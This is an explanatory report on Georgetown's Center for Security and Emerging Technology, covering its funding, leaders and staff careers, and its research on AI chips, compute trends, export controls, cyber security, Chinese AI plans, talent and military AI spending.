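# Research leaders of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and their work in government

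## CSET and the people who have led its research

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington, DC. Its staff study how artificial intelligence, advanced computing and biotechnology affect national and international security, and they write mainly for US policymakers. The centre began in 2019 with two people and had 63 full-time staff in 2023. Several of its researchers later took government posts. In CSET's annual report for its fifth year (CSET 2023), Dewey Murdick, then executive director, wrote that its early studies of the semiconductor supply chain had "laid part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises US chipmaking.

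Compute and export controls come up throughout the research. *Compute* is the computing power needed to train an AI system and to run it afterwards. It comes mainly from specialised chips, which a government can count and, at least in principle, withhold. *Export controls* are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad, or allow it only under licence. They might stop an American company from selling its best AI chips to buyers in China, and might also cover the machines that a Chinese factory would need to make those chips itself.

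### Founding and funding

In an interview CSET published in 2025, Helen Toner, who helped found the centre and now runs it, said there had been "a real gap in the policy space". Officials had to make decisions about AI with too little independent analysis from people who understood the technology. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch the centre. Jason Matheny, its first director, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies.

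*Georgetown University*, Open Philanthropy's public account of the grant, gives reasons for it besides better briefings. Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and thought that whether the results were good or bad would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It also shared a worry from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, that national security officials often equate technological superiority with security. A country can be ahead in AI and still suffer an accident or enter an arms race that nobody planned. Open Philanthropy wanted "safety-conscious" advisers whom defence and intelligence officials would take seriously, and it checked Matheny's standing with leaders in defence and intelligence before making the grant.

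Open Philanthropy acknowledged that knowledge of advanced AI might be too thin for anyone to give useful advice, and that CSET might do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and so bringing on regulation too early. The case for funding CSET also rested heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It gave a further $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million in August 2021, by which time Matheny had left and Murdick was in charge. The August grant was for general support over three years, particularly for work on security and AI. With the first grant, the total comes to $101.92 million, which fits the "more than $100 million" in CSET's own announcement of its enlarged funding.

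Other donors have since given smaller amounts. In March 2022 the CyberAI Project, a programme on AI and cyber security that CSET started in 2020, received $3 million over three years, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists only Open Philanthropy as giving more than $10 million, but its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not include Open Philanthropy among the donors for 2025. The top donors that year were Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, with at least $1 million each. Apple gave between $15,000 and $99,999, and the chip designer Nvidia, whose foreign sales are restricted by US export controls, gave less than $15,000.

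CSET requires its donors to respect its independence. Under its policy, the research agenda is based on policymakers' questions and the staff's judgement. Employees must declare outside interests to their managers, who can take them off a project. There has still been a dispute over donors' influence.

### How CSET organises its research

In 2023 CSET had five lines of research. "Assessment" dealt with the testing and failures of AI systems, and "Applications" with their use by the US government and its allies. Researchers in "Compete" studied innovation policy, investment and export controls, while "Workforce" covered education, talent and immigration. The fifth, "Peer-Watch", was about the legal and illegal ways China and other countries acquire technology. Three other efforts spanned these lines: the CyberAI Project, a programme of grants for technical research, and the Emerging Technology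 Observatory (ETO), which offers CSET's datasets and tools to the public.

By 2025 CSET's list of teams had changed to include biotechnology and governance, and "Compete" was no longer on it. Work on Compete's subject matter continued, with the data and governance teams both working that year on an interactive guide to the chip supply chain. In autumn 2026 CSET was looking for someone to lead a new team on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) and another person to lead research on national security applications.

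Data scientists and translators support all the teams. The data scientists maintain nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, according to CSET's *Who We Are*. The translators work on foreign documents, mostly Chinese. By the end of 2023 they had translated 510 into English, and CSET had made 192 of them public. Few officials in Washington read Chinese policy papers in the original, so the translations are useful even to people who never read a CSET report.

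The director of analysis runs CSET's team of policy analysts and is responsible for the quality of its reports. CSET's *Director of Analysis*, an advertisement for the post with a closing date of 14 April 2025, describes a job that involves more editing and managing than writing. The director reports to the executive director, sets research priorities with the other leaders and helps decide which projects go ahead. The director also manages outside review, checks that the methods and recommendations are sound, and trains a staff of more than 25. The advertised salary was $210,000 to $235,000.

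Senior fellows and research fellows lead CSET's research projects. The *Frontier AI Research Lead* job is open to either rank, with the same duties: design studies with the data scientists, write reports, brief officials and supervise junior analysts. A research fellow needs at least three years of experience in research and policy analysis and can expect to earn $100,000 to $130,000. A senior fellow needs five years in senior public posts, or ten in the private sector, and can expect $160,000 to $190,000.

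The research fellowship is also meant to be temporary. In an earlier advertisement, CSET described research fellows as generally less than ten years out of graduate school and encouraged them to enter public service afterwards. CSET offers people near the end of their stay the chance to work in a federal agency for a year under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a US law that lets universities and some other organisations lend staff to federal agencies for a limited time. One goal of the 2019 grant was to prepare people for "key roles within the policy community", so the funder was partly paying for a high turnover of researchers.

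### The succession of leaders

Three people have run the centre. Murdick, its founding director of data science, succeeded Matheny and led it for "nearly five years" (CSET 2025), which puts the handover in late 2020 or early 2021. Toner replaced him as interim executive director on 2 September 2025 (CSET 2025). She had worked for Open Philanthropy before joining CSET at its start, where she was in charge of strategy and later also of research grants. A notice on her CSET staff profile, *Helen Toner*, still called her interim when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026. In July 2026 CSET's staff list, *Our Team*, gave her title as executive director, so the appointment seems to have become permanent between those dates.

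Igor Mikolic-Torreira was the first director of analysis and built up the analytic team, according to CSET's *Igor Mikolic-Torreira*. He has a doctorate in mathematics and spent many years at the Center for Naval Analyses, some of them at sea with carrier strike groups. He later worked in the office of the Secretary of Defense and led research on military cyber operations at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. He held the CSET post by January 2022, when a CSET staff list showed him under Murdick. Georgetown University opened the search for a successor on 18 December 2024 with *Director of Analysis, Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2024). He remains at the centre as a non-resident senior scholar.

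His deputy was Margarita Konaev, a political scientist who had studied urban warfare and armed conflict in the Middle East, Russia and Eurasia. While deputy, she also held a research fellowship on military AI and Russian military innovation. CSET's page *Margarita Konaev* now lists her as an alumna and mentions an adjunct post at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

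Cara LaPointe became director of analysis in autumn 2025, so CSET changed its executive director and its head of research within a few months. LaPointe is an engineer who spent more than two decades as a naval officer. According to CSET's *Cara LaPointe*, she then co-directed an institute at Johns Hopkins University on the safety of autonomous systems and later led strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy. Both heads of research came to CSET with technical doctorates and long careers in or around the US Navy. Owen Daniels works under LaPointe as associate director of analysis.

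Toner wrote in CSET's 2025 annual report that the leadership used the change to review its strategy. It chose to put more into studying the US and Chinese technology sectors, continue its work on AI in national security, expand its work on frontier AI, and invest in Project ATLAS, a new effort to extract usable data from the world's scientific papers.

### The researchers and their present positions

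William Hannas is the only researcher in the table below who has kept the same title since CSET's founding. He came from the Central Intelligence Agency, where he was the main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch. Others came from AI policy. Carrick Flynn had been assistant director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, where Toner and Remco Zwetsloot were research affiliates. Zachary Arnold, a lawyer, wrote on investment and immigration as a research fellow and went on to lead the ETO, according to CSET's *Zachary Arnold*.

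The positions in the last column come from CSET's July 2026 staff list. The list includes non-resident scholars and affiliates as well as employees, so anyone missing from it has no current tie with CSET that the center lists. Their absence doesn't indicate where they work now.

| Person | Role at CSET | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igor Mikolic-Torreira | First director of analysis | Oversight of research; background in military cyber operations | Non-resident senior scholar, CSET |
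| Margarita Konaev | Deputy director of analysis and research fellow | Military AI; Russian military innovation | Not on CSET's list; adjunct post at the Center for a New American Security (undated profile) |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow from 2019; first director of the CyberAI Project | Cyber security and statecraft | Not on CSET's list; present post unconfirmed |
| Andrew Imbrie | Former researcher; title unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not on CSET's list; present post unconfirmed |
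| Saif M. Khan | Researcher in April 2020; title unconfirmed | US–China technology competition | Not on CSET's list; present post unconfirmed |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst from 2019 | Chinese technology transfer and scientific priorities | Lead analyst, CSET |
| Emelia Probasco | Senior fellow | Military uses of AI | Senior fellow, CSET |
| Zachary Arnold | Research fellow, later ETO project lead | Investment, immigration, AI safety, public datasets | Not on CSET's list; present post unconfirmed |
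| Andrew Lohn | Senior fellow; later leader of the CyberAI Project | AI and cyber security | Senior fellow, CSET |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Research fellow | AI workforce, immigration, research security | Not on CSET's list; present post unconfirmed |
| Carrick Flynn | Research fellow | Technology law, AI policy, export controls | Not on CSET's list; present post unconfirmed |

Seven of the eleven have left CSET. Zwetsloot, whose CSET profile consists mostly of work on foreign students and skilled migration, went on to found the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government. Flynn, who argued for narrow controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in work collected in CSET's *Carrick Flynn*, ran unsuccessfully for Congress in 2022.

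### Reports without a house view

CSET takes no collective position on the questions it studies. Toner told CSET's interviewer that "rather than having a house view, different researchers can hold different perspectives", even on the most contested issues, and she credited Murdick with setting the example. A report therefore represents only its authors' views. The director of analysis can send a report back because the method is weak or the recommendation does not follow, but should not stop it for contradicting a colleague's earlier report. In its advertisement for the post, CSET asks the director to keep the centre's output "harmonious" as well as rigorous, which is slightly at odds with this approach.

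Under its funding policy, CSET does not lobby or advocate for policies, though its publications may include the researchers' own assessment of what would promote security. In practice, the distinction is less clear. CSET has sent comments in its own name to the Department of Homeland Security on rules for foreign students, and to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers most US export controls, on the chip supply chain. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025, Daniels told the BBC that parts of it looked promising "in terms of recommendations that we previously made to the government".

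"CSET recommended" thus usually means that two or three named people recommended something, and another fellow at the center may have disagreed. If a US rule later resembles what a report proposed, it resembles those authors' argument, and some of them had by then joined the government.

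## Calculations and tests on chips, computing power and cyber security

Ben Buchanan argued in 2020, before he worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, that computing power deserved more attention. His Foreign Affairs article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which the magazine Al Majalla republished in full, reduced competition in AI to a "technical triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. Algorithms learn from data through trillions or quadrillions of calculations, so data and algorithms are of little use without fast processors. Officials talked a great deal about data and algorithms, and China was doing well in both. They treated computing power as a dull commodity, though it was the part of the triad in which the United States and its allies had a structural advantage. Buchanan advised policymakers to consider spending more on research and restricting exports of certain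 processors or manufacturing equipment. Hardware is easier to control than software, datasets or algorithms, which are easy to copy.

### Why the newest chips matter

CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), by Saif M. Khan and Alexander Mann, provides the technical groundwork. Khan, a research fellow at the centre, had degrees in physics and had worked for a decade as an intellectual property lawyer, according to CSET.

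Khan and Mann began with the decline of the general-purpose chip. From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. General-purpose chips improved so quickly, and sold in such numbers, that specialised chips struggled to compete. Once transistors were only a few atoms across, shrinking them further became harder and more expensive. Progress slowed just as AI was creating a large market for chips that did one kind of work well.

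That work consists of enormous numbers of identical, independent calculations. An ordinary processor does them largely in sequence, while an AI chip does many at once. An AI chip also uses less precise numbers, which takes fewer transistors per calculation, and some designs hold an entire AI algorithm on the chip to save time fetching it from memory. Khan and Mann estimated that these chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than ordinary processors. They calculated that a thousandfold gain was equivalent to 26 years of Moore's law improvements in ordinary processors.

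Older chips have larger transistors, which are slower and use more electricity for each calculation, so training a large model on them takes longer and costs much more in electricity. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, a short brief based on the same research, Khan (2020) estimated that chips from the most advanced factories were at least 10 times more cost-effective over a three-year life than similar chips made with old technology, and that specialised design added a further factor of 10 to 1,000 for training. Multiplying the two gives the brief's headline range of 100 to 10,000, which is wide mostly because the benefit of specialisation is uncertain.

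The cost model behind this work also estimated what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, charged per wafer and per chip in 2020. Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips in batches. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The prices below are from the model's table, as CSET reproduced it from a news article. The last column is the wafer price divided by the chip price.

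| Generation | Price per wafer | Price per chip | Implied chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 | 12 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 | 22 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 | 40 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 | 71 |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* describes a hypothetical chip with 90.7 billion transistors that measures 610 square millimetres at 5 nm. The same design takes up far more silicon in an older generation. A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16/12 nm wafer but holds nearly six times as many of these chips, so the price per chip falls by 28%, from $331 to $238. Moving from 7 nm to 5 nm raises the price per chip by $5, but the chip runs 15% faster on the same power or uses 30% less power at the same speed.

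The newer chip is only moderately cheaper to buy, and much of the saving comes from lower running costs. The table also can't be used to reproduce Khan's tenfold figure, because he counted all chips at 16 nm or below as state of the art and compared them with chips older than any in the table.

TSMC has never confirmed the prices. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Scotten Jones (2020) criticized how Khan and Mann had estimated them. Jones's company sells rival cost models, so he had a commercial interest, but his objections are specific. Khan and Mann wrote off about 25% of a factory's capital each year. TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years and buildings over ten, so even a new 5 nm line loses less than 20% a year, and a 90 nm line from the early 2000s has nothing left to write off. Khan and Mann also assumed the same profit margin for every generation. Jones concluded that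 their prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by a factor of ten. His corrections would strengthen Khan and Mann's conclusion, because they make old chips more expensive and new ones cheaper.

The findings in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) more seriously challenge the claim that a developer without state-of-the-art chips would find it "virtually impossible" to keep up. Large Chinese firms were still obtaining chips that the United States had banned from sale to them, according to the paper. Chinese laboratories had also trained leading models on permitted chips, including Nvidia's H20, by improving their training software. This is good evidence that a legal threshold for chip performance can fail. It is weaker evidence that developers could keep up using old or general-purpose chips, because the H20 is a weakened version of a modern AI chip.

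### The machines behind the chips

When Khan wrote his brief, only 8.5% of the world's chip factory capacity could produce state-of-the-art AI chips, and American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled essentially all of that 8.5%. Those factories depended on chipmaking equipment from American, Dutch and Japanese firms. A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to others.

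The most complex of these machines uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print circuit patterns on the wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it. Each machine cost about $120 million in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware, and a 5 nm chip could need as many as 14 layers printed this way. ASML estimated that a factory needs one machine per layer for every 45,000 wafers it produces a month. A factory producing 45,000 wafers a month would therefore need up to 14 machines, which would cost nearly $1.7 billion, not counting other equipment.

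Khan and Carrick Flynn based a policy proposal on this in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (April 2020). According to CSET, they argued that the United States and other democracies had a strategic interest in keeping China reliant on them for the best chips, especially while Beijing was investing heavily in its own industry. Chinese firms were equipping their new factories with imported machines. If exporting countries withheld the machines, China would have to continue buying finished chips, and the exporters would keep the revenue and the option of cutting off supply later.

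One objection to export controls is that they give China a reason to develop substitutes. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy Dutch machines has little use for inferior local ones, but if it loses access to them, it becomes the local supplier's first large customer. Khan's brief suggests a reply. China was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency, so restraint would not have removed the motive, and the technology had taken decades of expertise and hundreds of billions of dollars to develop. He thought that concerted limits could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for "at least a decade, if not longer", though the advantage might eventually end.

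Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. That is a small share for a company with such strong backing, but it doesn't settle whether the controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 worked, because nobody knows what Chinese firms would have built without them. The fast memory that AI chips need has also become an important chokepoint. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it, and Epoch AI thought it was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

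Buchanan still defended the emphasis on compute after leaving government. In late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he argued that a lead in compute gives the United States time but does not make it safe. He thought the lead would disappear unless the country also expanded its energy supply, its capacity to enforce the rules and the government's own use of AI.

### How long could compute keep growing?

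Control over chips matters most if AI developers keep needing more of them. OpenAI researchers found that the compute used to train record-setting models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET's CyberAI Project asked what would happen if that growth continued, and doubted that it could.

They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations a second, which would take an ordinary laptop about a year. It cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or around $1.65 million at this deliberately low price. The trend line for the largest model reached just over one million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021, which would have cost more than $450 million.

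Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies the cost by about 11.5 each year. At that rate, going from $450 million to $26 trillion, about the size of the US economy on Lohn and Musser's assumptions, takes roughly 16 doublings, or 54 months. Their projected cost therefore passed US gross domestic product in June 2026, after overtaking the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, in October 2022 and the Apollo programme's annual share of the economy in October 2024.

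Falling chip prices would have delayed the crossing only slightly, to November 2026 if the compute available for a dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Lohn and Musser also estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and that by the end of 2025 the trend would have required all of them for three years to train a single model. A tenfold error in the supply estimate would have delayed that point by only a year. The largest models also no longer fitted on one processor, so developers had to divide them among hundreds, and the traffic between processors slowed training.

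Lohn and Musser concluded that the growth trend in compute used by the largest AI models would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. More progress would then have to come from better algorithms and narrower applications, so they advised the government to put more effort into training and attracting researchers, and less into outspending rivals on compute. They did not expect better algorithms to make up the whole difference. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers had cut the compute needed for one image-recognition benchmark by a factor of 25, while the compute used by the largest models grew 300,000 times.

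By June 2026, nobody had spent the US national income on a model. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first known model to pass 10^26 calculations, or about 1.16 million petaFLOPS-days. On the old trend, a model would have reached that level about three years earlier. The largest run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary was Grok 4, at roughly 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. On the old trend, the largest run would have used nearly six billion by the time Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a thousand times as much.

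Training also remained affordable. The most expensive known training run was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data. With costs growing 3.5-fold a year, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects that single runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not continue, though it may never have described the field very well. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* shows that training compute for a larger set of notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, so some of the apparent slowdown may come from OpenAI's choice of record-setting models.

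Lohn and Musser's expectations about what would follow have held up less well. Training compute has grown by a factor of five a year, which is slow only compared with 11.5, and has still multiplied about 10,000 times since 2020. Epoch AI's account of what has driven AI progress is "dominated by scale". AI chips have also improved faster than Lohn and Musser allowed for, with performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years since 2023. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.

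A company's total spending includes more than the cost of one training run. AI developers also use a lot of compute on experiments to find better ways of training, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. This matters for the argument because better algorithms depend partly on compute, whereas Lohn and Musser treated them mainly as what developers would turn to when compute became too expensive.

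Lohn returned to the question in a later report, *Scaling AI*. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* reports that demand for the largest models seems to be slowing and that open-source developers overwhelmingly download smaller ones. Training compute did grow more slowly, but falling demand for the largest models is hard to reconcile with the spending since then. Growth in training compute could still slow further because part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027.

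### What researchers said they needed

CSET also surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies, and Musser and colleagues published the results in April 2023. *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* says that talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them, and that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were".

This is compatible with the spending figures because most AI researchers don't train frontier models. A university group that adapts an existing model may well gain more from another good engineer than from another thousand chips. The survey shows what researchers thought limited their own work, which can help officials divide a research budget. It can't show what limits the few companies at the frontier, where a handful of people decide how most of the compute is used. The extrapolation in *AI and Compute*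 has the opposite weakness because it covers only the largest models.

CSET's page on Khan lists a January 2026 workshop report about AI companies that use their own systems to speed up research, so that each generation of AI helps build the next. To the extent that this works, companies may increasingly be able to use chips to make up for some of a shortage of researchers.

### Attack and defence

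The CyberAI Project's other work is about how people can use AI systems or attack them. In 2021 Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues examined whether GPT-3 could produce disinformation at scale. Lohn and Josh Goldstein later wrote about how hard it is to identify AI-generated text in disinformation campaigns. That difficulty also makes it hard to find out how far the 2021 concern has come true, because a count of detected campaigns will miss those that used a language model well.

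Lohn has also studied attacks on AI systems. Vision software usually shrinks an image before analysing it, and he described how an attacker can make a picture that looks completely different once it is shrunk. In 2022 he and colleagues tested adversarial patches, which are printed images designed to fool a vision system, against software that detects objects from overhead. Earlier research on patches had mostly altered the pixels of a digital image.

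He has also used mathematics to study whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. One set of models covers phishing, the discovery of software flaws, and the race to patch or exploit them. Policymakers can change the inputs to see which improvements would matter most. In a later paper, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn looked at the number of attacks. The copies of a computer worm all try the same thing, so they tend to succeed or fail together against any one target, while AI agents might each try something different.

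Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attempts. A thousand identical attempts amount to one, with a 0.1% chance of success. If the thousand are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If a second defence is just as good and fails independently of the first, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The risk from all thousand then falls to about 0.1%, roughly the same as from a single attempt against one defence. This calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, but two products that share a flaw may both fail against the same trick.

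Lohn's 2025 report, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examines the many parts of cyber security in turn and does not reach a single answer, according to CSET. He was still undecided when he testified on 30 April 2026 before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. "It is not clear yet who benefits between attackers and defenders," he said, as CSET (2026) reported. He said attackers were mostly experimenting, while defenders were starting to get more help from AI than they could handle, and attackers might be able to turn some of it against them. Lohn had worked on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, in 2023 and 2024, according to the commission's biography of him.

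Lohn's main subject that day was the theft of AI technology, which is also a way around the chip chokepoint because a stolen model gives the thief the product of all the compute used to train it. He called China's incentives "mixed", since Beijing has banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips while actively working to acquire expertise, hardware and models. He recommended federal cyber security standards, policies to attract and keep talent, and action against chip smuggling and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. He also wanted Congress to require AI companies to show that they can protect their technology from theft before they receive any public help with energy, water, finance or regulation.

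## Documents, surveys and field study on China, talent and military AI

William Hannas has spent much of his career studying ways to get technology from another country other than theft. He works with Huey-Meei Chang, CSET's senior specialist on Chinese science and technology. They use public sources, mostly in Chinese, such as government plans, research papers, institute websites, and speeches by scientists and officials. Hannas has a doctorate in East Asian languages and once worked as a codebreaker, according to CSET's *William Hannas*.

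His reports on technology transfer describe how China has extended long-established practices, such as recruiting scientists abroad, to AI. In the summer of 2025 he testified on the subject to committees of both houses of Congress. He accepts that protecting technology reduces scientific exchange. He has also proposed a national centre to analyse foreign science from open sources, because he thinks China values such sources more than the United States does. Documents of this kind are good evidence of what Chinese agencies set out to acquire, but they rarely show whether a laboratory could make an acquired technique work.

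### Chinese plans for general AI

Hannas and Chang have also studied China's research towards general AI, which would match or exceed people at most mental tasks. American companies have mostly pursued it through large language models. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether China's leading scientists expect that approach to succeed. They drew on public statements and government plans, and searched for papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models. Of the 78 papers they found, 63 were on topic. A specialist read these and picked out 24 that dealt with weaknesses such as invented facts, poor reasoning and a lack of contact with the physical world.

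Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical of China's language models and compared them to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Outside CSET, the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes similar complaints, including one from a former president of the China Computer Federation that people exaggerate isolated successes.

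It is harder to show that China is taking a different route. Several of the 24 papers try to improve language models, for instance by fine-tuning them more efficiently or adapting them to specialised fields. Tang Jie, one of the scientists quoted, founded the language-model company Zhipu and thinks that scaling "still has a long way to go". The search only picked up papers that mentioned both subjects, so it can't show how Chinese researchers divide their effort between language models and the alternatives.

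Hannas and colleagues also gave their own view that language models lacked a core "reasoning engine" and that there was no theoretical basis for expecting one to emerge from predicting the next word. This view has held up poorly, as language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. China's wider range of research may still succeed, but expecting language models to fail is now a poor reason to think so.

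The alternative with the most official support is embodied AI, in which a system learns by acting in the physical world or a simulation of it. A robot that drops a cup learns something it could not learn from text, and it can share what it learned with other robots. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traced the idea from a Beijing city notice in May 2023 to the national government's annual work report in March 2025. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan, or $13.8 billion. A national guide to grading embodied systems makes human-level AI its top grade.

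Plans like these show where officials intend to put money. According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, Chinese robotics companies still depend on Nvidia's AI chips and software for humanoid robots, though they are quickly finding domestic suppliers for other hardware. Embodied AI also overlaps with language models. China's industry ministry wants robots to have a "brain" based on large AI models, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming, whom Hannas and colleagues quote in support of embodiment, says a language model can serve as that brain.

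*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the city as the test bed for this approach. Two groups of state-backed researchers are working there, one supplying AI to local industry and the other building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people meant to help officials predict the effects of their decisions. The AI is supposed to become more capable as it learns from the city. Most of the paper's information about the simulator comes from the people building it. Testing the simulator properly would require comparing its forecasts with what later happened in Wuhan.

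Wuhan's AI Computing Center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. Running at full speed, it would take about 40 years to do the calculations used to train a frontier model such as Grok 4, so it could not train a frontier language model alone. All the city's centres together, with a projected 30 exaflops in 2025, would take a little over six months. Zhu wants systems that learn from little data, so he may not need that much computing power.

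So far, China's clearest results have come from language models. Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap with the best Western ones despite having less compute, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. In testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023.

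Hannas and Chang acknowledge that the Chinese term they translate as "general artificial intelligence" can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. A city plan to promote general-purpose AI is weak evidence of a race to build a machine with human abilities. A commentary in The Wire China argued that the race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI (artificial general intelligence) to justify it. Hannas and Chang have a good answer for part of the research community, since scientists such as Zhu say outright that human-level AI is their goal. It is less certain how much of the Chinese state shares that goal.

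### Graduates, jobs and investment

In *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot, Zachary Arnold and two colleagues used career records to show that more than 80% of foreigners who earned AI doctorates at American universities stayed in the country. Foreign students made up around two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields, so even a modest fall in the share who stay would affect many laboratories.

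A later study covered science and engineering as a whole. In *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022), Jack Corrigan, James Dunham and Zwetsloot estimated that 77% of foreigners who earned American doctorates in these fields between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in February 2017. The rate was about 90% for Chinese graduates and 87% for Indians. These figures are a poor guide to what later graduates have done, and they leave out anyone who chose to study elsewhere.

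In 2020, Catherine Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed recent AI doctoral graduates of leading American universities to find out what influenced their decisions. Many non-citizens reported serious trouble with the immigration system. Stay rates alone don't show this, because someone who struggles with visas for years can still count as having stayed.

China's output of doctorates has grown quickly. In *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), Zwetsloot and colleagues projected from enrolments that by 2025 Chinese universities would produce more than 77,000 STEM doctorates a year, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Without foreign students in the American count, the ratio would be more than three to one, but that overstates China's lead in available talent if most foreign graduates stay in the United States. Degree counts are a poor measure of quality, though they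 found that much of the growth was at China's better universities.

CSET's more recent work on talent is about jobs. In June 2026, Sonali Subbu Rathinam and Ronnie Kinoshita published a method for separating people who develop AI from the much larger group whose jobs involve it, according to CSET's *Reports*. Estimates of an AI workforce can vary widely depending on where researchers draw that line. The regional results are in PATHWISE, a CSET tool that shows where colleges train AI and cybersecurity workers and where employers want them.

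Arnold dealt with a similar problem in investment data. In *Tracking AI Investment* (2020), he and two colleagues counted nearly $40 billion of disclosed investment in private AI companies in 2019, but estimated that the total could be as high as $74 billion because many deals have no published price. He later led the Emerging Technology Observatory. In 2025 its staff improved the Map of Science, which groups related research papers, and updated the chip supply chain guide to show where China had made progress, according to CSET's annual report.

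### Budgets and purchase records

Military spending is harder to follow, even in the United States, which publishes much of its defence budget. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020), Margarita Konaev and colleagues searched the Pentagon's research budget for work on both technologies. In a follow-up on cooperation between soldiers and machines, they reported that only 18 of 789 research items on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI mentioned "trust". This suggested that the Pentagon was spending heavily on machines and paying little attention to whether soldiers would rely on them sensibly. A word search can exaggerate the neglect, though, because engineers may call the same problem reliability or testing.

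To study the Chinese military's use of AI, CSET's researchers examined purchase records that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes to attract suppliers. A 2021 study found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 records from 2020. The study estimated that the PLA was spending $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year on AI, which CSET described as roughly equivalent to US military spending on it. About 120 of the contracts were for autonomous vehicles, according to The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*, and just over 60 were for intelligence and surveillance.

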